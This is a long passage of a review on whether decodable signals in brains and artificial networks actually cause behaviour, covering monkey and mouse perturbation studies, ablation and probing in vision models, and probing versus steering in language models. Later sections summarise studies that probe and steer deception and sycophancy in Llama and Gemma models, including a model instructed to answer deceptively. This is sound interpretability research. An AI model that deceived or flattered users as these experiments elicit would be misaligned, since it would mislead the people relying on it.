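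O'Shea and colleagues used light and electric currents to stimulate monkeys' motor cortex during reaching. The stimulation changed the reaches only to the extent that it altered activity within the few dimensions that the task normally used. An experimenter who measured only the size of the change in firing might have concluded that motor cortex had little influence on the arm.

Karpova and Kiani (2016) also point out that some of the activity in a circuit may have a negligible effect on a particular computation, and that relatively few dimensions often contain the information about a task. This helps to explain null results, but researchers could use it to explain away almost any of them, as they could with compensation in LIP. The explanation is persuasive only if they use separate data to identify the dimensions that have little effect, then show that an equally strong perturbation in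 another direction does change behaviour. Restricting perturbations to natural activity patterns would not solve the problem either, because planning activity is natural and doesn't move the arm during planning.

### Stimulating chosen neurons

The most direct way to run that comparison is to choose which neurons to activate. Researchers can now record from individual neurons with a microscope, learn what each one responds to, and use patterned light to stimulate a selected group. In 2019, Marshel and colleagues did this in the visual cortex of mice trained to tell two orientations apart. Stimulating neurons that preferred one orientation led the mice to respond as if they had seen it. When the researchers stimulated enough of these neurons, the activity spread to others with similar preferences. This activity was much closer to a natural pattern than an electric current could produce, but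 because it spread, neurons outside the chosen group might also have caused the response.

Choosing which cells to stimulate doesn't remove the problem that Otchy's group found. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits in vivo* (2022) warns that any manipulation may change the brain's state, for example by changing the threshold for perception, so a change in behaviour may not come from the stimulated circuit alone.

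The timing of a perturbation matters as well as the choice of cells. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* (2021) described matching a circuit's natural patterns in both space and time as an emerging challenge. *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* (2026) points out that activity follows particular paths through the space of possible states, usually in one direction. A perturbation can therefore produce a natural pattern at a point in the sequence where it never normally occurs. The paper suggests distinguishing "on-dynamics" perturbations, which follow the usual path, from "off-dynamics" ones, which typically include the extra spikes that experimenters trigger in single neurons.

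Researchers cannot try every combination of neurons, so some use models to choose which ones to perturb. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2026) uses artificial networks reconstructed from brain recordings to predict the effects of silencing neurons. The researchers then calculated how strongly each model neuron influenced the animal's movement. Briefly stimulating a few dozen neurons selected this way changed the movement of a simulated mouse. In a real mouse, the same procedure would test both the neurons and the model, so a failure could mean either that the cells do not matter or that the model had the circuit wrong.

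## Artificial networks in which every unit can be tested

Artificial networks avoid several problems of animal experiments. Researchers can record every unit, switch any of them off completely, and rerun the same trial with nothing else changed. If the connections are kept fixed, the network can't relearn the task after a perturbation, though other units may already carry the same information. Researchers can therefore use trained networks to check whether a method of analysing brain recordings gives the right answer.

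### A decodable signal that barely affects the choice

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, ran such a check using a task that monkeys had done in an earlier experiment. Each stimulus has a colour and a direction of motion, and a cue indicates which of the two should determine the choice. Langdon and Engel trained a recurrent network of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory, which learned to choose by the relevant feature and ignore the other.

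A linear decoder trained to predict the motion from the activity of all the units did so equally well whether motion or colour was relevant. This suggests that the network keeps irrelevant motion signals at full strength and disregards them only at a later stage.

Langdon and Engel then fitted a much smaller circuit to the same activity. It had eight nodes: two each for context, motion, colour and choice. Its equations are

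y = Qx
dx/dt = −x + f(w_rec x + w_in u)
z = w_out x

Here y is the activity of the 50 units, x is the activity of the eight nodes, u is the input and z is the output that gives the choice. Q specifies how each node's activity spreads across the units, the w terms are connection strengths, and f replaces negative values with zero. Unlike the decoder, this model has to reproduce the network's choices as well as its activity, and its nodes can influence one another.

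The small circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity. In it, the motion-context node inhibited the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibited the motion nodes. Along the circuit's motion axis, the motion signal was strong when motion mattered and suppressed when it didn't. The two analyses therefore led to different conclusions about whether the network suppresses irrelevant motion.

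Langdon and Engel tested which axis mattered for behaviour by adding the same amount of activity along each. On trials where motion was relevant, a push towards "right" along the circuit's axis produced more rightward choices, while one along the decoder's axis had little effect. They also weakened the connections that, according to the small circuit, suppress colour when motion is relevant. Colour then began to affect choices on those trials, as expected from the circuit.

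A network with two units shows how the axes can differ. Suppose the choice depends only on unit 1, and motion changes the two units by (1, 1) when it is relevant and by (0, 1) when it is not. Unit 2 signals motion equally well in both contexts, so a decoder trained on both will weight it more heavily, but stimulating it does not change the choice. Unit 1 is less useful to the decoder because it responds to motion only when motion is relevant, even though it alone determines the choice.

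The stimulation result is weaker evidence of suppression than the change to the connections, because Langdon and Engel pushed activity along the decoder's weights, which can differ from the pattern of activity that motion produces. The small effect shows that this direction has little influence, but not that the whole response to irrelevant motion has none. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out more generally that many probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions, so accuracy can't identify the direction a model uses.

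### What this suggests about prefrontal cortex

Earlier researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing this task. Using methods similar to the linear decoder, they found that neurons represented the stimulus almost as strongly when it was irrelevant as when it was relevant, which seemed to rule out suppression. Langdon and Engel fitted their circuit to the same recordings and found clear suppression in both monkeys. When they removed the connections between the circuit's nodes, the fitted model showed less suppression, so the disagreement depends largely on whether the analysis allows the variables to interact.

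They could not stimulate along either axis in the monkeys, so they examined errors. On trials where colour and motion pointed to opposite choices, the irrelevant signal was less suppressed before errors than before correct answers. This fits their account, but like choice probability, it is a correlation with behaviour. The activity the circuit described also accounted for only 11% of the variance in one monkey's recordings and 7% in the other's.

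Work on simpler networks supports their doubt about the earlier conclusion. The effect of an input I on a decision depends on its overlap with a selection vector s, the direction along which activity has a lasting influence on the choice. In the two-unit example, s is (1, 0). The difference in an input's effect between contexts is

Δ(I·s) = ΔI·s̄ + Ī·Δs

where Δ means the relevant context minus the irrelevant one, and a bar means the average of the two. In the first term, context changes the input. In the second, it changes how the network reads the input.

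Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, trained networks with connections so simple that only the first mechanism was possible. A standard analysis still found a strong representation of the irrelevant input, because context has to remove only the part of that input along s. They credit this argument to Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), who pointed out in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* that existing recordings could not distinguish the two mechanisms. A strong irrelevant signal in prefrontal cortex is therefore poor evidence against suppression, but it doesn't show that suppression occurs.

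### Measuring each unit's contribution

Ablating one unit at a time can miss units that back each other up. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, dealt with this by using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the members of a group. If v(S) is the output of a network in which only the units in group S are active, adding unit i changes it by

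Δ_i(S) = v(S with i) − v(S)

A unit's Shapley value is the average change in output when that unit is added, taken over all the orders in which the units could be added. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of two units is active, and 0 otherwise. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so single ablations would make both look unimportant. But when the units are added one at a time, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each unit comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

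Fakhar's group applied the method to a recurrent network of 36 units that continued a chaotic time series. They set the connections between the units at random and trained only the output weights, which combine the units' activity. Because 36 units can form about 69 billion groups, the researchers estimated the contributions from a random sample of orders. They calculated each unit's contribution at every moment of the series, and the units' contributions added up to the network's output.

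A unit's activity was a poor guide to its contribution to the output. One unit contributed a great deal even though its activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007. Three units had very similar activity, but the correlation between activity and contribution was strongly positive for one, strongly negative for another, and absent for the third.

Fakhar and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the rest of the network processes a unit's activity. If the next stage adds its inputs, each input contributes exactly its own activity, or twice that if the stage then doubles the total. Many artificial units instead pass the total through a function such as tanh, which squeezes it between −1 and 1, so the effect of one input depends on the others. An input of 1 raises the output by 0.76 if the other inputs add up to 0, but by only 0.004 if they add up to 3. The output weights also mattered in the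 trained network. The unit with the largest weight had little activity but a widely varying contribution, while the unit with the smallest weight had the opposite pattern.

The experiment is strong evidence against judging a unit's importance by how active it is, but weaker evidence about decoding. Fakhar's group did not train decoders, and a decoder could read a very weak signal if the noise were weaker still. They also retrained the output weights after each removal, so their measure includes some compensation for the missing unit, although they report that this did not affect the main pattern. They measured how much each unit contributed to the output rather than to its accuracy, so a large contribution doesn't show that the network needs that unit to perform well.

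### A vision model that counts objects

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared decoding and perturbation in a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes a list of numbers, called a token, for each one. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the whole image for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count between one and ten black shapes, which it eventually did without error.

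They perturbed the model by activation patching, which means copying activations from one image's run into another's. In one test, both images contained the same square in the same place, but only one image had a second object. When they copied the square's middle-layer token from the two-object run into the one-object run, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Copying in the other direction changed it from 2 to 1. Because the square was identical in both images, its token must have carried information about the rest of the image by the middle layers.

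Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from a single token.

| Token | Layers | Accuracy of the probe | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weak but rising | Yes |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | No |
| CLS | Middle | Above 90% | No |
| CLS | Final | Already above 90% in the middle layers | Yes |

The middle-layer tokens seem to carry only a rough count. In an image reduced from three objects to one, restoring the remaining object's original token raised the answer from 1 to 2 in the eighth and ninth layers, but never to 3. In an image reduced from four objects to one, this raised the answer to 2 in the seventh to ninth layers and had no effect in the last three layers. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

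Part of the mismatch comes from how the tokens were tested. The probe had to find the exact count, whereas the main patching test only had to move the answer between 1 and 2. A token that distinguishes only "one" from "more than one" could change the answer in the patching test without giving the probe the exact count. The probe was also trained on only 750 images, while each token contains 768 numbers, so more training images might have improved it.

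The architecture helps explain why patching fails in the final layers. A standard model of this type takes its answer from the CLS token alone, so an object token cannot affect the answer after the last exchange of information between tokens. In this respect, the final object tokens resemble V4 under muscimol.

The CLS token's lack of influence in the middle layers needs another explanation. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers were still adding information from the object tokens, which would undo the effect of the patch. They call this account preliminary, but if it is right, the null result is like the one in mouse premotor cortex, where the intact hemisphere restored the plan after the other was silenced.

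A much larger model also has a direction that is causally strong but hard to decode from. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) examined Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes images and text, as it worked on two kinds of reasoning problem. In the model's most causally important layer, a probe using all the activations identified the kind of problem every time. Decoding from just the direction with the strongest causal effect was correct 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

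The random directions' scores varied so much that the causal direction's score was not reliably worse. The causal direction may also control something other than the kind of problem, which would explain its poor score. The random directions' high score is more informative, because it shows that a probe can succeed using almost any direction in the layer when two kinds of input differ as obviously as these did.

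### Selective units in image networks

An older line of research seemed to show that units tuned to one category hardly matter. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that drives it most and μ_rest is its average for all the others. They then removed units one at a time. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, selectivity barely predicted the damage (a correlation of 0.095). In a network that classified photographs, removing the more selective units tended to do less damage (−0.428).

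These figures depend on measuring performance across all classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit selective for beds. Removing it hardly changed overall accuracy but badly impaired recognition of classes related to beds.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed groups of units from four image networks and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. Removing units that were both selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one layer, removing such a group lowered "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Probes could also identify the class accurately from groups that responded less to it than to other images, but removing those groups did not stop the network from recognising the class.

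Later experiments found large effects when researchers removed whole groups of similarly tuned units. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) studied a network that had learned from images without labels. They removed all its face-selective units and identified the ten categories most impaired. On separate images, accuracy for these categories fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. Removing scene-selective units raised accuracy for the same categories by 2.4 points. Removing random groups of the same size produced no such pattern. Categories that normally activated a group more strongly lost more accuracy when it was removed, which agrees with Hayne's finding about active units.

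*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* likewise reports that removing emotion-selective units cut performance at recognising emotions by up to 80%, while removing the same number of random units barely changed it.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of driving units as well as suppressing them. They adapted a model that handles images, sound and text so that units with similar responses lay close together, as they often do in cortex. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of units in its vision component almost abolished face identification but largely spared bodies, scenes and objects. Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every stimulus. Driving the units for other categories had much weaker effects.

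The early null results therefore came largely from removing one unit at a time and averaging over classes. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning early in training, which ablating units in a finished network cannot reveal. Similarly, Kawai's rats needed motor cortex to learn a task but not to perform it once learned.

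### What small networks can establish

A small network can show that it is unsafe to infer that a signal affects behavior because it can be decoded. In Langdon and Engel's network, a linear decoder found a strong signal along a direction that barely affected the choice. Neither incomplete silencing nor slow recovery can explain this result.

Testing an artificial network cannot show which mechanism the brain uses. Langdon and Engel trained 200 networks from different random starting points, and all of them suppressed the irrelevant feature. The networks performed the task equally well but fell into three groups with different patterns of connections. They may all have suppressed the feature because they had similar designs and training. Brain activity is also more complex than the activity of these networks. Eight patterns accounted for 97.9% of the variance in the main network's activity,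 whereas the monkeys' prefrontal recordings needed 40 patterns in one animal and 31 in the other to account for about half.

Full access doesn't make every perturbation easy to interpret either. Researchers usually ablate a unit by setting its activity to zero, but Morcos and colleagues found that holding it at its average value did more damage. A unit's measured importance therefore depends partly on what replaces its normal activity.

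The results from Qwen3-VL-8B suggest that decoding and perturbation can also give conflicting results in large models, but a few cases aren't enough to tell how often this happens. Huang and Chang studied one trained copy of a model that only counted simple shapes. A large language model handles many tasks, and a direction that has no effect on one may affect another. Researchers can perturb any unit or direction in such a model, but they can't try every combination on every input, so the results depend on which directions and prompts they choose.

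## Probing against steering and ablation in language models

In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues pointed out that probes detect what a language model encodes, which may differ from what it uses. Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing to test for this difference. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the method as finding a feature's direction with a linear probe, removing that direction from the activations and measuring how much the model's performance changes. According to Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, a probe's accuracy did not reliably show how much a task depended on the property it read. In newer experiments, researchers also steer models to compare how well the same direction works for reading a concept and for changing it.

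### One family of directions, used in two ways

A direction is a list of numbers, one for each activation in a layer. To use it as a probe, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number and add up the results to get a score. To steer, they add the direction to the activations. Earlier experiments compared trained probes with the mean difference, which is the average activation for texts that have a concept minus the average for texts that lack it. The mean difference sometimes steered better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested a continuous range of directions between the trained probe and the mean difference.

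They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Let Δμ be the mean difference, and let Σ_W be the covariance of the activations within a class, meaning among texts that all have the concept or all lack it. A standard choice for separating the classes is the discriminant, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, which gives less weight to activations that vary a lot for other reasons. The family of directions is

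w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ takes full account of the variation within classes, and a very large λ ignores it and leaves the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average variance of an activation within a class. They had fewer texts than activations, so Σ_W had no inverse and small values of λ could only stand in for the discriminant.

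Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated activations with within-class variances of 9 and 1, and the concept raises both by 1. The discriminant gives the less variable activation nine times the weight of the other. When λ equals τ, which is 5 here, the weights are proportional to 1/14 and 1/6, so the ratio falls to about 2.3. When λ is very large, the weights are nearly equal.

A direction could seem good at steering only because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker measured the side effect of each direction on 200 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia:

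K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p_T)

Here p₀ and p_T are the model's next-token predictions without and with steering, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two are identical. They steered at six strengths, then used the results to estimate each direction's effect at the same small value of K. Krauzlis's laboratory had similarly matched the silencing of two brain areas by its effect on saccades.

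For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how much more likely the model rated the true answer than the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive over negative words. The researchers scored probes by comparing texts with and without the concept, using the same calculation as choice probability, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

### Why the best probe steered less well

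Probing worked best near λ = τ, with scores of 0.96 to 0.98, and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept met their test for this pattern.

That count is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because layers of the same model are not independent tests and the rule also allowed ties, in which the best steering directions were no closer to the mean difference than the best probes. But in the six combinations examined in most detail, the two sets of directions did not overlap.

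The decoder-weight result from brain imaging explains the pattern. Multiplying a decoder's weights by the covariance of the activations turns them into the activity pattern, and for the discriminant this gives a multiple of the mean difference. In the two-activation example, multiplying the discriminant's weights of 1/9 and 1 by the variances of 9 and 1 gives equal values again. The discriminant is therefore the better filter for reading the concept, while the mean difference shows how the activations change when the concept is present.

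If a push affects behaviour only through its component along the mean difference, the size of the shortfall is also predictable. For directions near the best probe, the cosine with the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46 (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles), and the side-effect budget allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. With a cosine of 0.3 and a push 1.4 times as strong, for example, the direction should have 0.3 × 1.4 = 42% of the mean difference's effect. This kind of calculation predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, though it underestimated some of the effects.

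The detailed results depended on which texts were used. In the main experiment, the sentiment probe read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt used only the first 24 words and an added phrase. A repeat of the experiment used matching texts. The table gives the steering effect at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

| Concept and model | Original texts | Matched texts |
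|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 54% |

With the original texts, the best sentiment probes, some of which lay at 3τ, steered about as well as the mean difference. Much of that agreement seems to have come from the mismatch between the texts. The 130% figure for Gemma is also misleading, because removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's own effect by about two-thirds. The general pattern held when the texts changed, but the mean difference was not always the best direction for steering.

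Probing and steering agreed better for a third concept, whether a model could reach the right answer to a factual question. Steering towards "unknown" made the models say more often that they did not know. For questions where the wrong answer varied when the researchers asked again, steering with the mean difference raised the rate of such replies by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma. A direction from the probe end of the family raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, so it was clearly weaker only in LLaMA. Where the models consistently repeated the same wrong answer, the mean difference raised the rate by 5 points at most. Steering may therefore fail because the model strongly favours its current answer, even if the direction matters.

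Probes also transferred between models more reliably than steering did. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's activations to another's. A transferred probe kept 81–91% of its above-chance performance, while a transferred mean difference kept 44–93% of its steering effect. The maps fitted the concept texts rather poorly, which could explain some of the loss in steering.

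### The angle between detecting and controlling

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, looked for the same mismatch in the angle between directions. They found the clearest agreement when they asked Gemma 2-2B, a small model, for answers in JSON, a format for structured data. The model always wrapped its answers in extra formatting marks. One direction, built from the model's output weights for an opening brace and for those marks, predicted whether the marks were about to appear. Adding this direction removed the marks from every answer, whereas none of 100 random directions did.

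The researchers then asked the model about places and events that don't exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated these questions from questions about real things. But the model usually invented an answer, and steering along the mean difference between the two kinds of question made it refuse less often. Strengthening a single feature that responded to unknown names did not change how often it refused. Steering along another direction that also detected these questions, built from the output weights of cautious opening words, cut invented answers from about 70% to 40%.

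The direction built from cautious words had a cosine of 0.12 with a refusal direction built the same way. Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 in four models and treat this small alignment as a real regularity. The alignment may come largely from their word lists. Both directions promoted "I" and opposed "The", while one promoted "It" and the other opposed it. If all the word vectors had equal length and were at right angles to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real word vectors don't meet these conditions exactly, but the same lists could still produce a similar alignment in every model.

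The researchers also found that the angle is a poor guide to whether steering will work. Two directions that each detected invented names almost perfectly were nearly at right angles to each other, so there was no single detecting direction to compare with the refusal direction. Even for the JSON format, a detector built from activations was almost at right angles to the direction that controlled the marks. Llama-3.2-1B had a similar angle to Gemma's but refused all the questions about invented things.

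A more useful test was whether the direction that controlled a behaviour could also detect it. Detection was almost perfect for the JSON format, but scored only about 0.7 for invented names. Galeone's group also turned the detecting direction 15 degrees towards refusal. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 real questions. But they didn't test the unturned direction on the same questions. In a pilot with 20 invented names, the turned and unturned directions differed by only one refusal, so it is unproven that turning the direction helped.

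Probing and causal tests can also agree in one model but disagree in another for the same kind of concept. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions for the relation between a category and its members. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, the directions worked fairly well both for decoding the relation and for influencing the models' word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they often worked reasonably well for decoding but had only a weak influence on predictions.

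### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared probing with steering for three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B: deception, recognition that a situation has high stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim). They built directions from mean differences and from logistic regression, a standard classifier. They also varied how they combined activations across the text, using the last token, an average, or weights learned during training.

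To measure steering, the researchers gave the model a transcript without the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. A score of 1 meant steering had shifted the model's yes-or-no answer by as much as the average difference between its answers for transcripts with and without the behaviour. The table gives results on kinds of text they had not used for training.

| Behaviour | Best detector | Its score (0.5 is chance) | Best steering direction |
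|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.722 | Mean difference |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 0.774 | Mean difference |
| Sycophancy | Mean difference, last token | 0.879 | Logistic regression, learned weights |

The results for deception and high stakes agree with Sadeghi and Becker's, but those for sycophancy reverse the usual pattern. The reversal may come from the data. The sycophantic and honest replies followed a template and differed mainly in the last word, so averaging over tokens diluted the difference. The last-token direction detected sycophancy best and might also have steered well, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it.

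Detection and steering agreed on one of the two deception test sets, where the averaged mean difference was both the best detector, with a score of 0.992, and the best steering direction. But its steering effect was only 0.046 at the highest strength, so this is weak evidence that the direction controls deception.

The size of the effect depended as much on the outcome measured as on the direction used. Bajwa and Poesio also had another model rate the steered model's own replies from 1 to 10. On the unfamiliar high-stakes texts, steering with the mean difference moved the yes-or-no answer by 1.34 but raised the rating only from 1.67 to 2.38. The direction strongly affected how the model judged a transcript but barely affected what it wrote. Anyone claiming that a direction is causal therefore needs to specify which behaviour it changes.

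### Which parts of a truth probe affect the answer

Some parts of a probe direction may not affect behaviour even when the whole direction does. Tiwari and colleagues examined a probe on Gemma-2-9B that distinguishes true statements from false ones. They gave the model simple factual statements and instructed it to answer deceptively, replying "True" or "False".

The researchers divided the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes activations as a sum of many features, few of which are active at once. If feature i has activation f_i and direction d_i, the score of a probe with weights w is approximately

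score ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i)

Two rankings of the 16,384 features had only 12 of their top 100 in common. The first ranked features by the size of w · d_i, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The second ranked them by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the feature. The overlap is still far more than the 0.6 features expected by chance, so what the probe detected was at least partly related to the answer.

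They then removed three kinds of feature from the activations. Removing a set of 54 features high in both rankings changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features high only in the probe's ranking and 1% for random features. The gap was smaller with 16 features in each set, where the shared features changed 12.1% of answers and the probe's top features 6.1%. It narrowed further, to 12.2% against 8.5% for the features high only in the probe's ranking, when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

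Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the experiment does not show that the model ignores that direction. The ranking by w · d_i leaves out f_i, so it can favour features that are rarely active. When the researchers instead chose 16 features by their contribution to the probe's score, removing them changed 17.6% of answers, more than removing the 16 shared features. The probe was therefore a fairly good guide to the features that mattered, as long as the researchers also considered how active those features were.

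Ranking features by sensitivity alone was no better, since removing the top 16 changed only 5.4% of answers. Sensitivity measures the effect of a small change to a feature, while ablation removes the feature, which changes little if the feature is already near zero.

Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. In one test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues take the fact that most changes were to "False" as evidence that the features carry a signal for "True". But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, so far more answers could change to "False" than to "True".

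The study covers one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder, and the model could answer only "True" or "False". The same features might matter less, or differently, when a model writes a long deceptive reply. The result is good evidence against judging features only by how closely they align with a probe, but weak evidence about how often probes detect information that models don't use.

### Steering outside the normal range

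Steering can change behaviour by damaging the model's output. When Galeone's group steered Gemma too strongly, the model repeated the word "Paris". In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy test, steering along the mean difference at a strength of 1 raised the sycophancy rating from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10. But coherence fell from 9.21 at a strength of 0.5 to 4.17 at a strength of 1, and to 1, the lowest possible rating, at a strength of 2. The yes-or-no measure of sycophancy also moved the opposite way from the rating, so the high rating is poor evidence that the direction controls sycophancy.

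Tiwari and colleagues found that the model still gave a valid answer after every ablation. That rules out the most obvious failures, but a model can give a valid answer for an abnormal reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive in normal use but begin to influence behaviour when an intervention produces unusual activations. The effect on the model's answer is then real, but it does not show how the model normally works. Jazayeri and Afraz raised the same objection to stimulating neurons in patterns that the brain never produces.

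A straight push can cause this problem even if it starts and ends in a normal state. Suppose a pair of activations, plotted as a point, always lies on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which is only 0.71 from the centre. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a language model predicting numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. When researchers steered the model in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700, its predictions at 500 were much more spread out than they should have been. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes moving the activations along the curve they naturally follow.

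### Self-repair after ablation

Ablation has the opposite weakness, because other parts of the model can make up for what researchers remove. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that removing one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, caused another to contribute more. This was surprising because layers are never removed in normal use. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar effects in several models after removing individual attention heads, which make up an attention layer, but described the repair as imperfect and noisy.

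*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the computation behind this prediction. Removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three heads and their eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

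To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measured

growth = effect of removing a head after the main heads are gone − its effect in the intact model

This measure ranked the known backups above other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the result depended on which heads were removed. When the researchers removed the main heads but held the selected backups at their normal output, the model's preference for the right name fell sharply. This is strong evidence that the change in the backups preserved the behaviour, much as one hemisphere of a mouse's premotor cortex can restore a plan in the other.

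Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that the backups switch on. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, where one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of only removing the signal in these neurons, they varied its strength, s, from its normal value of 1 through 0, which favours neither answer, to −1, which favours the wrong one. They found that the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

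contribution = b + g × s

Suppose that b is −1 and g is −2. At the normal s of 1, the component contributes −3, which counts against the right answer. It contributes −1 when s is 0, and +1, in favor of the right answer, when s is −1. The component follows the same rule throughout, although its change of sign may look like compensation. Of 81 components that the main neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably in this way, and 52 of those had a negative g.

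If this account is right, ablation is less misleading than it seems. In the intact model, a signal that supports an answer also drives components that suppress that answer. Removing the signal removes the suppression too, so the small change in behaviour correctly measures the signal's net effect, though it understates the signal's direct effect.

The straight lines are good evidence against an abrupt switch, but the researchers chose components connected with words for truth and falsehood, and other kinds of self-repair may work differently. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes in another language model, Pythia-410M. As researchers removed ten heads one at a time, backup heads contributed more and the opposition from other heads fell almost to zero, so a single mechanism is unlikely to explain every case.

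### Resistance to steering

A model can also recover from steering while it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them towards an unrelated concept. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it explained how to calculate a probability. It wrote about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and started again. A judging model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75, although the steering continued throughout.

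Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so less than 1% of the time, but they also differed in model family or training, so size may not be the reason. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The measure counts only recoveries that the model states in its response, so unstated ones may be more common.

Much of the recovery probably begins when the model processes its own off-topic text. When McKenzie's group gave an unsteered model the start of an off-topic answer, the model corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than a steered model did. But the on-topic text explained only about half of how well the steered model continued after a correction. The group also found 26 features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Setting these features to zero reduced successful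 recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8% of responses, so they contribute to the behaviour but don't explain most of it.

Resistance this rare can't explain most failures to steer. It could matter more when a prompt encourages it, because telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the subject if it drifted raised successful recoveries to 14.8%. When a model recovers, scoring only the final part of its response would underestimate the effect of steering, much as averaging over a whole session can hide a brief effect of silencing LIP.

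### What a random network can seem to show

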